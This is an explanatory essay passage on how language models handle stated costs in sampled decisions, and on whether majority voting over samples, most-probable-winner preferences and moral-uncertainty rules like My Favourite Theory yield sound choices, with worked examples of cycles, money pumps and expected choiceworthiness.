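### Do sampled choices respond to stakes?

Some models respond when one mistake is more serious than another, and the best evidence comes from emergency triage. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave six models, each at three levels of reasoning, 1,248 versions of written medical cases. One query asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. A separate query asked for a recommendation and stated how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary referral, from 100 times less serious to 100 times more. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad, the patient should be sent to hospital when the probability of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%. The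 researchers then worked out which ratio of seriousness between the two mistakes best explained each model's recommendations.

GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning, and so did the DeepSeek V4 models when they reasoned first. With reasoning off or at its minimum, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted their behaviour to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios.

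When the prompt stated no costs, the recommendations still implied a cost ratio, which varied with the model and the level of reasoning. Someone who leaves the costs out therefore still gets samples that reflect a cost ratio, but doesn't know which one.

An earlier experiment on four diagnosis tasks gave less consistent results. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that stated costs usually moved choices in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's choices moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

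A more basic problem is that small models can mishandle stated costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on yes-no decisions with stated costs. When the prompt asked only for a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of each model's actions contradicted the probability in the same response. The payoffs also shifted the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random sampling would explain, although the evidence was the same. Putting costs in the prompt can therefore distort a model's estimate of the facts. Training on decisions that kept the original estimate and applied the right cutoff reduced both errors, but less reliably when the costs appeared in an unfamiliar form.

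Models adjust much less to the cost of a mistake when the cautious option is to give no answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 99% for a penalty of 100. The models, which included Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered almost every question whatever the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same pattern for 11 frontier models with penalties from 1 to 100.

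A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is weighing the stakes either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models to answer only if their chance of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues (2026) abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that never answers.

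Telling a model to consider the consequences of its answer does not replace stating what those consequences are. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two additions to the prompt on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse. One was a simple hint about refusing, and the other asked the model to assess the risk of each question before answering. The risk instruction scored higher overall than the hint for only one of four models.

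The results on triage and abstention do not necessarily conflict. Both options in triage are ordinary recommendations, while abstaining goes against the habit of guessing, which accuracy tests reward because a guess never scores worse than no answer. Releasing or holding a batch is closer to triage, so a capable model that reasons first would probably respond to the stated costs.

But the experiments with stated costs scored individual answers, and a majority vote could hide a partial shift in those answers. If higher stakes raise the share of "hold" answers from 30% to 45%, the model has become more cautious, but the result of the vote is still "release".

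### Applying the cutoff in code

A program can ask the model only for a probability and apply the cutoff itself, so the model doesn't have to weigh the penalties for mistakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried this with the models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions. Under high penalties, it improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost zero, which is the score for abstaining on every question. None of the ten scored above zero, though, so never answering would have been better still. The models' stated confidence was far too high for the cutoff to work properly.

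Past cases with known outcomes can correct for this. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose the cutoff that would have had the lowest cost on a sample of its own reviewed cases. This works even if the model's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, as long as riskier patients still get higher ones. The sample needs to resemble the cases the program will be used on. Moon adjusted models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the cutoff to another. At a threshold of 75%, this method did worse than offering "I abstain" as a reply.

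Splitting the work across several prompts can also help. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) compares a single step-by-step prompt with a chain of separate prompts. On medical questions with a high stated risk, the chain raised one model's score from 0.14 to 0.47, but it lowered some other models' scores when the risk was low.

### Abstaining or asking a person

Another option is to act only on a clear vote and otherwise return no answer or ask a person. If the program in the batch example required 90% agreement, it would refer the 80–20 vote to a pharmacist and avoid the release. But it would still release a batch on 92 of 100 votes, which is below the 95.2% cutoff, and the 90% requirement would stay the same even if contamination became ten times as costly.

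Whether to ask a person should also depend on the costs. Suppose a pharmacist always finds the right answer and a review costs 1. Releasing without a review is better only if $100(1-p)$ is less than 1, so the batch must have more than a 99% chance of being clean. Holding without a review is better only if $5p$ is less than 1, so that chance must be below 20%. The program should ask the pharmacist about any batch whose chance of being clean is between 20% and 99%.

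This range is far from symmetrical. If vote shares are again treated as probabilities, a vote of 98 to 2 in favour of "clean" is worth reviewing, while a vote of 85 to 15 in favour of "contaminated" is not. A program that requests a review only when the vote is nearly even would miss most of the cases where a review is worthwhile. At the cutoff, releasing and holding both have an expected loss of $LG/(L+G)$, or 4.76, and at any other probability the better of the two has a lower expected loss, so a review that costs more than 4.76 is never worthwhile.

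Returning no answer has a cost as well. A batch that nobody releases stays in the warehouse, so for this company abstaining is the same as holding. Lei and colleagues include such costs in their formula. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $L$ and an unnecessary refusal costs $C$, the model should answer when its chance of being correct is at least

$$\frac{L-C}{1+L}.$$

For a wrong answer that costs 10, the cutoff is 91% if refusing is free and 73% if refusing costs 2.

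Answering only when the samples agree can make the answers more reliable. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* uses the term "trust" for the probability that an answer is correct, given that the vote produced one. On the earlier yes-no test with an easier and a harder half, a majority of three samples was right 59.4% of the time. If the program answers only when all three agree, it answers 55% of the questions and gets 69% of those right.

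It is less clear whether vote shares are a good guide to which answers to withhold. Lei and colleagues tested this on two small models by ranking responses by confidence and replacing the lowest-ranked ones with refusals. Compared with relying only on the model's own choice to answer or refuse, ranking by the vote share among five samples changed the score by between −1.5 and +0.2 points out of 100. Ranking by the model's stated confidence raised it by 2.9 to 6.2 points.

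Even a strict agreement rule misses errors that every sample repeats, such as the unanimous wrong labels in the contract study described earlier. A lawyer who reviewed only the split votes would have seen none of them.

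## Does any established decision theory recommend the most frequent answer?

Expected utility theory recommends the most probable answer when only an exact match counts. When the answers are actions, whether it recommends the most frequent one depends on why the samples disagree. Suppose ten samples split 6–4 between two suppliers. Each sample may have estimated the expected utility of both contracts with a different random error, or each may have assumed one possible course of events and picked the supplier that did better under it.

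A vote usually finds the better of two options when the samples are noisy estimates of their value, but when the samples are imagined outcomes, it finds the *most probable winner*, the option most likely to turn out better than its rivals, regardless of the margin. Economists have shown that preferring the most probable winner has consequences including cyclic choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Samples could also differ because they apply different moral theories, which is a separate problem.

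### Noisy estimates of two options

Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the model's average estimates of the expected utility of A and B, and let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the errors in one sample. The sample recommends A if

$$(U_A-U_B)+(e_A-e_B)>0.$$

If the combined error $e_A-e_B$ has a symmetric bell shape around zero, it favours each option equally often. Any real advantage for A then raises A's expected share of the votes above one half, so a large enough vote will almost always choose A. If each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1 and the options differ by 0.5, a single sample picks the better option 64% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples picks it about 99.8% of the time.

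The symmetry matters because a vote can go against the average estimate when errors are lopsided. In the medicine example, 60 samples slightly favoured release and 40 strongly favoured holding, so the vote chose release even though the average estimate favoured holding. More votes would only make that result more certain. A question about insuring against a rare flood could produce a similar split if most responses never mention the flood and a few give it great weight.

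Even with symmetric errors, the vote recovers only the model's own average estimates, including any error that every sample shares.

### Three options and unequal errors

In a *random utility model*, each option's value varies randomly and the chooser takes the option with the highest value. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an early one in 1927. In these models, the guarantee for two options doesn't extend to three.

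Evans, Rivest and Stark (2014), in *Leading the Field*, studied options that are equally good on average but whose values vary by different amounts. With two such options and symmetric errors, each comes first half the time. With three or more, they proved that the most variable one is the most likely to come first. For three independent normal variables with standard deviations $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$, the chance that option 1 comes first is

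$$p_1=\frac{1}{2\pi}\arccos\left(-\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_3^2)}}\right).$$

If the standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1, the noisiest option gets 42.8% of the first choices and the others get 28.6% each. To come first, an estimate has to beat the higher of the other two. That one is usually above average, and a noisier estimate gets that high more often. The noisiest option is also the most likely to come last, but a vote over first choices doesn't count last places. Evans and colleagues use the same result to explain why small schools so often have the highest average test scores, since an average over fewer pupils varies more.

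An option with noisier estimates can win even if it is worse. Suppose two options are worth 10 and are estimated with errors of standard deviation 1, while a third is worth 9.5 and is estimated with errors of standard deviation 3. The third gets about 37% of the votes and the others about 32% each, so a large vote almost always returns the worst option. Against either of the others alone, the third would lose 44% to 56%. A model's estimates probably vary most for options it knows little about, such as an untried supplier, so a vote among several options may favour the unfamiliar one.

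The problem disappears if the errors are independent and equally variable. Evans and colleagues show that a better option is then always at least as likely to come first as a worse one. A well-known example is the Plackett–Luce model, in which an option's share of first choices is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With weights of $e^{u_i/T}$, this is the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities.

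A program that collects the estimates themselves can avoid the problem by averaging them. The third option then loses, because its estimates average 9.5 however noisy they are.

### One imagined outcome per sample

If a model must choose between a sure payoff of 3 and a gamble that pays 4 with a probability of 55% and otherwise nothing, majority voting can select the option with the lower expected value. When each sample simulates one outcome of the gamble and picks whichever option pays more, 55% of the samples pick the gamble and 45% pick the sure 3. The gamble wins the vote, although its expected value is only 0.55 × 4 = 2.2.

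Majority voting gives a lower average payoff here than following one sample. A program that follows one sample takes the gamble 55% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.55 × 2.2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.56. As the number of votes grows, the program takes the gamble almost every time, and its average payoff falls toward 2.2. The votes would still split 55 to 45 if the losing outcome were −1,000 instead of 0.

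Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, call the one-sample version of this procedure "random sampling". The chooser draws one outcome from each option and prefers the option with the better draw. Thompson sampling, a standard machine-learning method for choosing among uncertain options, similarly draws one possible value for each option and takes the option with the highest draw. This keeps a program trying options that might turn out well. A vote over many such draws would lose that benefit because it would nearly always return the option most likely to be best.

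It is unclear how often language models reason like this. In the gamble above, the prompt states the probabilities, so a competent response calculates the expected values and chooses the sure 3. A model is more likely to imagine a single outcome when the prompt gives no probabilities. Asked whether to launch a product in March, it may describe one plausible course of events and recommend whatever would work best in that case. One test is to make the bad outcome worse and see whether the votes change. In the triage experiments, GPT-5.4's recommendations followed the stated costs closely, which is hard to explain if each sample considers only one outcome.

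### Axioms for the most probable winner

Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, worked out which axioms describe a chooser who always prefers the option more likely to give the better outcome. The choice is between two lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and the lotteries are independent of each other. In the working-paper version, Blavatskyy proves that five axioms are necessary and sufficient:

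- *Completeness:* for any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Continuity:* if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some random mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.
- *Stochastic dominance:* the chooser prefers a lottery that is at least as likely as its rival to reach every level of outcome, and more likely to reach some level.
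- *Weak independence:* if the chooser is indifferent within each of two pairs of lotteries, the indifference carries over to mixtures of the pairs, provided that the changes in probability from one pair to the other are proportional.
- *Fanning-in:* when the best outcome is nearly certain, a small chance of missing it matters equally whatever the chooser gets instead. When the worst outcome is nearly certain, a small chance of escaping it matters equally whatever the chooser gets instead.

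The published article arranges the axioms differently, as solvability, convexity, symmetry and fanning-in.

Blavatskyy calls fanning-in arguably the least intuitively appealing of the five and notes that expected utility theory violates it. Fanning-in makes the size of a win or loss irrelevant, so the chooser is indifferent between a middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, whatever those outcomes are. For example, a sure 3 is exactly as good as a coin toss between 0 and 4, or one between 0 and a million.

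John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from four axioms: completeness, continuity, transitivity and independence. A preference for the most probable winner satisfies completeness and continuity. It can violate transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Blavatskyy proves that the preference is always transitive for independent lotteries over the same three outcomes, but cycles can appear with four or more outcomes.

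It also violates *independence*, which says that a preference between two lotteries should not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. In the earlier choice, the gamble beats the sure 3 by 55 to 45. Suppose each option now pays out only if its own separate coin lands heads. The gamble then pays 4 with a probability of 27.5%, and the other option pays 3 with a probability of 50%. The gamble gives the better outcome 27.5% of the time, the other option does so 0.5 × 0.725 = 36.25% of the time, and otherwise they tie at zero. The preference has reversed, although both options were mixed with nothing in the same proportion. An expected-utility maximizer would keep the same preference, because both expected utilities move halfway towards the utility of nothing.

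An axiomatization like this lists precisely which axioms you accept if you choose the most probable winner, but it doesn't show that anyone should choose that way.

### The formula behind it

Expected utility gives each lottery a score of its own. No such score can represent a preference that runs in a circle, so the theory of the most probable winner scores pairs of lotteries. If the first lottery gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$ and the second gives $x_j$ with probability $q_j$, the score is

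$$\phi(p,q)=\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,q_j\,\psi(x_i,x_j).$$

The chooser prefers the first lottery if the total is positive. The function $\psi$ is 1 if the first outcome is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 if they are equal, so $\phi$ is the first lottery's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. For the gamble against the sure 3, $\phi$ is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

This is a *skew-symmetric bilinear* utility function. Swapping the two lotteries reverses its sign (skew-symmetric), and it is linear in the probabilities of each lottery (bilinear). Peter Fishburn introduced the general form in 1982. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) notes that if such a chooser's preferences are also transitive, the chooser has a *weighted linear* utility function, which Chew introduced in 1983.

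Expected utility fits the same formula and differs only in $\psi$, which sets how much each win or loss counts. If $\psi(x,y)=u(x)-u(y)$, the double sum reduces to the difference between the two expected utilities. With utility equal to money, the gamble's score is 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.8, so the sure 3 has the higher expected utility.

### Regret theory points the other way

Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, also compares outcomes in pairs. People feel regret when they see that an option they rejected would have done better, and they rejoice when it would have done worse. The theory uses the same double sum, with $\psi(x,y)$ as the net advantage of getting $x$ when the rejected option would have given $y$.

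This might suggest that regret theory recommends the most probable winner, but its main assumption rules that out. *Regret aversion* says that large differences count disproportionately. For outcomes $x>y>z$,

$$\psi(x,z)>\psi(x,y)+\psi(y,z).$$

When every win counts as 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, which reverses the inequality. Blavatskyy calls the preference for the most probable winner a "simplified mirror image of regret theory". A regret-averse chooser for whom each one-unit step counts equally would like the gamble even less than an expected-value maximizer would, because losing by 3 would feel more than three times as bad as losing by 1.

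### A cycle

Three options have payoffs that depend on which of three equally likely states of the world occurs:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A pays more than B in states 1 and 3, B pays more than C in states 1 and 2, and C pays more than A in states 2 and 3. If each sampled answer is based on one state and recommends whichever of two options pays more in it, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one on average.

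All three options have an expected value of 2, so an expected-value maximizer is indifferent among them. A regret-averse chooser cycles in the opposite direction. A beats B by 1 in two states and loses by 2 in the third, and this chooser prefers B because the single large loss matters more to them than the two small wins combined.

This cycle needs only three outcomes because the options share the same states. Blavatskyy's result about three outcomes concerns independent lotteries, and if A, B and C were independent they would be interchangeable. Independent options can still cycle when there are more outcomes. Montes, Montes and De Baets (2018), in *Multivariate winning probabilities*, give an example with three fair dice:

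- X: 1, 3, 4, 15, 16, 17
- Y: 2, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14
- Z: 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 18

X beats Y with probability 5/9, Y beats Z with probability 25/36, and Z beats X with probability 7/12.

Shared states also allow a worse mistake. If 0.1 is added to each of B's payoffs in the table, B yields 1.1, 2.1 or 3.1 with equal probability, while A yields 1, 2 or 3. Everyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers more to less would choose B. But A still yields more in states 1 and 3, so a vote over many samples chooses A.

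More votes make cycles more frequent. If a program draws one fresh sample for each of the three comparisons in the table, it gets a cycle one time in three. Rubinstein and Segal prove that this is the maximum for a chooser who ranks each pair by one randomly drawn ordering of three options. When the chooser instead draws a separate outcome for each option, the maximum is 8/27, or about 30%. They take these low limits as a partial defence of random choice, since the chooser usually gets a clear ranking. That defence doesn't carry over to voting, because with 101 samples per comparison, each two-to-one favourite nearly always wins and the program gets a cycle about 99.9% of the time.

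A single vote on all three options cannot cycle. In the table, each option is best in one state, so the vote tends towards a three-way tie. For the dice, Montes and colleagues calculate that X is highest 41.7% of the time, Y 34.7% and Z 23.6%, which gives a ranking without a cycle. Cycles therefore matter for programs that compare options two at a time. If such a program drops the loser of each comparison, the result depends on the order of comparisons. For example, a program that starts by comparing A with C in the table will choose B, because C beats A and then loses to B.

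### What a money pump would need

A *money pump* is a series of trades that someone accepts one by one and that leaves them with their original holding and less money. The classic argument against cyclic preferences is that they make a person vulnerable to money pumps.

A program that starts with option C would pay to exchange it for B, then B for A, and then A for C. The fee for each trade can be as high as 0.99, because the new option beats the old one by a full point in two states. After three trades at that fee, the program holds C again and has lost 2.97, which is more than C's average value of 2.

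The money pump works only if the program receives the offers in pairs and in the right order, before anyone knows which state has occurred. The program must also follow each new vote without taking account of its earlier trades, and value the options only by comparing them with each other. A record of past trades or a single vote on all three options would stop the losses, but neither would justify the preferences that led to the trades.

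Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe a case where a cycle of choices does no harm. In an example from the statistician Colin Blyth, runner A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A bettor should back the likelier winner in each two-runner race, so the choices form a cycle. But a bettor who has backed A against B won't pay to switch to C, because C isn't in that race. If the offer also replaces the opponent, the bettor may accept, but only until reaching the race with the best odds. If the likelier winners' chances in the three races are 55%, 60% and 65%, the trading stops at 65%.

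### How a new option changes the winner

If 60 of 100 samples recommend option A and 40 recommend option B, A wins. Suppose the supplier of A then offers a slightly better version, and half of the samples that recommended A recommend the new version instead. The count becomes 30 for A, 30 for the improved A and 40 for B, so the program switches from A to B because a better version of A became available. An expected-utility maximizer who preferred A to B would choose the improved version or, at worst, stay with A.

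B wins only if samples that favour one version of A over B tend to favour the other too, and the difference between the versions is small enough that the choice between them is almost random. Near-duplicates, such as two plans from the same supplier, are the obvious case. If the improvement were reflected in every sample, all 60 votes for A would move to the improved A, which would win. B also loses in the Plackett–Luce model, where a new option takes votes from all the others in proportion to their shares. An improved A with about the same weight as A would change a 60–40 split into 37.5, 37.5 and 25, putting B last.

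A new option can change the winner even without near-duplicates. *Apple Pie Paradox*, a University of Waterloo teaching note that Cherry based on a talk by Blyth, describes a diner who rates pies from 1 to 6. Apple always scores 3. Blueberry has a 51% chance of scoring 1 and a 49% chance of scoring 5. Cherry pie has a 56% chance of scoring 2, a 22% chance of scoring 4 and a 22% chance of scoring 6.

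| Pie | Chance of being best of the three | Head-to-head results | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueberry | 38.2% | Loses to both | 2.96 |
| Cherry | 33.2% | Beats blueberry, loses to apple | 3.32 |
| Apple | 28.6% | Beats both | 3.00 |

With all three pies on the menu, blueberry wins a vote over imagined outcomes, even though it loses both head-to-head comparisons and has the lowest average score. Apple gets the fewest votes, but if the restaurant runs out of it, cherry beats blueberry by 61.8% to 38.2%. Apple wins both of its pairwise votes and cherry has the highest average score, so three reasonable-looking rules pick three different pies.

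If an option has more than half the votes, removing other options cannot make it lose. Montes and colleagues prove that an option's chance of being best in the whole set is never higher than its chance of beating any single rival, so a majority winner also wins every head-to-head comparison. Adding an option can still make it lose, as adding the improved A did.

A program could also replace the vote with *maximal lotteries*, a rule that uses pairwise results to give each option a probability, so that no other option or mixture beats the resulting lottery on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes the rule for training language models on human preferences, partly because near-duplicates don't distort its results. If the improved A beats both A and B by 60 to 40, the rule chooses it every time. In the three-state cycle, it gives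 each option a probability of one third. The rule needs a result for every pair of options, which a list of first choices doesn't contain. It still counts only how often an option wins, so it would choose the gamble over the sure 3.

### Defences of the rule, and replies

The case for choosing the most probable winner is strongest when the chooser knows which option is better in each respect but not by how much. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone comparing two options on twelve equally important dimensions, with only a ranking on each. If one option ranks higher on eleven, it is very tempting to call it better. They warn that with twelve or more options, even this strict rule can produce a cycle. They also cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that every method of combining rankings has some flaw, so a majority rule that sometimes cycles may be no worse than the alternatives.

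When a program samples a language model, its prompt can usually request an estimated payoff along with each recommendation. If the program collects only recommendations, the payoff sizes are missing because of how the prompt was written.

The rule is also safer when an option's wins and losses against its rival are similar in size. If they are equal on average, the option more likely to win also has the higher expected utility. Otherwise, the cutoff from the medicine example applies. The gamble wins by 1 and loses by 3, so it would need to win more than 75% of the time to have the higher expected utility, and it wins only 55%.

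Blavatskyy likewise limits the rule, as a practical shortcut, to options with equal or similar expected values, where a wrong choice loses little expected value. But a program has to estimate the expected values to check that they are similar, and it can then simply choose the option with the higher one. The shortcut therefore saves a computer almost no work, although it does save effort for a person comparing lotteries in their head.

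Blyth's defence was more basic. He argued that someone who wants to maximize the chance of having picked the better option is not obliged to want something else, and that the cycles follow from that goal. Pratt replied in 1972 that when a plausible criterion conflicts with transitivity, the conflict exposes a weakness in the criterion. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, reviewed the philosophical and economic arguments against cyclic choice and concluded that such choices can be justified.

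Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree with Blyth in principle but doubt that many people's goal is to get the best option available. A bettor's payoff depends only on who wins the race, so backing the likelier winner maximizes expected utility in the ordinary sense. Someone eating pie mostly cares how it tastes, and would rather have a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is.

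Most decisions a company might hand to a model are closer to the pie. A supplier that delivers a day sooner than its rival in most months but fails completely in the others is not the better supplier. Contests where only first place counts are closer to the race, though Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that winning isn't everything even in war, since losing a limited conventional war might be better than winning a global nuclear one.

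## Should a chooser follow the view most likely to be right?

Sampled answers can disagree because they are based on different moral theories. When the question is whether to kill one person to save ten, some answers might be based on the view that only the number of deaths matters, and others on the view that killing is wrong even when it prevents more deaths. Better estimates of the consequences would not settle this disagreement. Philosophers call the problem *moral uncertainty*, and two of the rules they have proposed for it resemble majority voting.

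### My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option

*My Favourite Theory* is the rule of following the moral theory in which you have the most *credence*, or degree of belief. *My Favourite Option* is the rule of choosing the action most likely to be right, where an action's probability of being right is your total credence in the theories that permit it.

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) describes a case in which My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option come to disagree. Someone has 40% credence in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten, and 60% in utilitarianism, which says to do whatever produces the most wellbeing. Both rules recommend killing the one. She then notices that her 60% is split evenly between two slightly different versions of utilitarianism. My Favourite Theory now recommends against killing, because the theory that forbids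 it has more credence than either version. My Favourite Option still recommends killing, because the two versions that support it have 60% between them.

A majority vote over actions resembles My Favourite Option, provided that each sample is based on a single theory. If four samples in ten forbid the killing and three are based on each of the two kinds of utilitarianism, the vote favours killing by 6 to 4. A program that voted on the theory first and then applied the winner would be following My Favourite Theory, and would not kill. Its result would depend on how finely it divided the answers, as with the program that counted "1/2" and "0.5" separately.

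Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed counting two theories as one only if you are certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and Ord object that this divides theories too finely. Suppose you have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in the view that benefits to worse-off people count for more, but you are unsure how much more, so you spread the 98% evenly over 98 versions. My Favourite Theory then follows utilitarianism, because each version gets only 1%. Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the objection assumes either My Favourite Option or some natural way of grouping the versions, and that a defender of My Favourite Theory could adopt that grouping too.

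### Vote shares and credences

Both rules require credences, and vote shares may not match them. As in the food company example, ten samples that each give a theory 55% credence might all vote for it. Vote shares also change with the temperature setting, which has no bearing on which moral theory is correct.

Training can also change which view a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi K2.6 favoured causal decision theory, a theory of rational choice, more after training on a game between near-identical players. Such training could change the result of a vote even if no one had found a new argument for the theory.

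Someone might adopt the vote shares as their own credences, perhaps because they trust the model's philosophical judgement. It would still be unclear whether they should act on the most likely view.

### When the less likely theory has more at stake

Gustafsson sets out the standard objection to My Favourite Theory with a choice between going up and going down. The numbers are the moral value of each option according to each theory, here with credences of 55% and 45%:

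| Option | First theory (55%) | Second theory (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, the chooser should go up. But going down has the higher expected value, at 4, compared with 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.2 for going up. More generally, if the credence in the first theory is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, going up has an expected value of $3+4\varepsilon$, which is below 4 whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/4.

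This case resembles the medicine example, in which the vote ignored the loss from releasing a contaminated batch. The difference is that a single company bore both losses there and could measure them in the same units, whereas each column here has its own unit. Multiplying both values in the first column by ten does not change the first theory, because only the relative sizes of the differences within a theory have meaning. But the expected value of going up becomes 27.95, against 23.8 for going down, which reverses the recommendation.

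Gustafsson and Torpman defend this rule by arguing that nothing fixes the exchange rate between the columns. Moral theories rarely specify how their units compare with those of other theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing and average utilitarianism by the mean. If one unit of the average counts the same as one unit of the total, then in a world of eight billion people the average theory will hardly ever affect a decision, and any other rate seems arbitrary. If no rate is correct, it is meaningless to claim that more is at stake under the second theory, and a chooser who follows the first has not overlooked anything.

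### The case for expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and Ord defend the rival rule, maximizing *expected choiceworthiness*, for cases where the comparison makes sense. An option's *choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given theory. The chooser averages this over the theories, weighted by credence, and picks the option with the highest average.

In one of their cases, a doctor has a single vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as human welfare. If she gives the human all the medicine, the human will survive with a disability, at a welfare of 50. If she gives it all to the chimpanzee, the chimpanzee will recover fully, at 100. If she divides it between them, each will reach 49.

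| Option | If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | If it counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Sharing is slightly wrong according to both theories, so the doctor can be certain it is not the best option, but it is the only option that avoids the risk of a grave wrong. My Favourite Option rules it out. If each sampled answer were based on just one of the two theories, sharing would get no votes, though an answer that took both into account could recommend it.

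The exchange rate is less of a problem here than in Gustafsson's table, because the two theories give human welfare the same value and differ only about chimpanzees. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues more generally that comparisons between theories should be based on their content, which would make some pairs comparable but perhaps not others.

My Favourite Option can also lead a chooser round in a circle, as a preference for the most probable winner can. MacAskill and Ord's example adds a certain loss at the end:

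| Theory | Credence | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| Theory 2 | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
| Theory 3 | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

A chooser who holds A will trade it for B, then B for C, then C for A′, because two of the three theories favour each trade. All three theories rank A′ below A.

MacAskill and Ord argue that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated the same way. Someone might be sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons, and unable to tell whether the doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, this person might need to find out which kind it was before deciding whether to eat chicken, which MacAskill and Ord find bizarre.

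It makes sense to assign chances to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike facts about the world, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is 7.

None of this answers Gustafsson and Torpman where theories really are incomparable, since expected choiceworthiness is then undefined.

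### Worse according to every theory

By 2022 Gustafsson had turned against My Favourite Theory, for a reason that requires no comparison between theories. Suppose you start with 50% credence in each of two theories. You are about to read a new argument that will raise one of them to 55%, and you think it equally likely to support either. The choice you face afterwards depends on which theory it supports:

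| The argument supports | Up, by theory 1 | Up, by theory 2 | Down, by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory recommends going up in both cases. Now suppose that theory 1 is correct. The probability that the argument supports it is then

$$P(\text{support}\mid T_1)=\frac{P(T_1\mid \text{support})\,P(\text{support})}{P(T_1)}=\frac{0.55\times 0.5}{0.5}=0.55.$$

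A policy of always going up therefore has an expected value of 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.2 according to theory 1, while always going down is worth 4. The calculation for theory 2 is the same, so the chooser can know in advance that always going up is worse whichever theory is correct.

My Favourite Option fails in the same way, and so do a Borda count weighted by credence and several methods that rescale the theories to give them equal influence. Gustafsson argues that this is hard to avoid because, without comparisons of stakes, the only difference between the options in a single choice is that one theory is slightly more credible, so the chooser goes up each time.

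Gustafsson gives a longer version in which chance alone determines the choice, and the result is the same. This version avoids the assumption, which may seem unrealistic, that the choice depends on which theory the argument supports. A chooser could avoid the loss by making a plan at the start and keeping to it, but would then have to ignore the new moral evidence.

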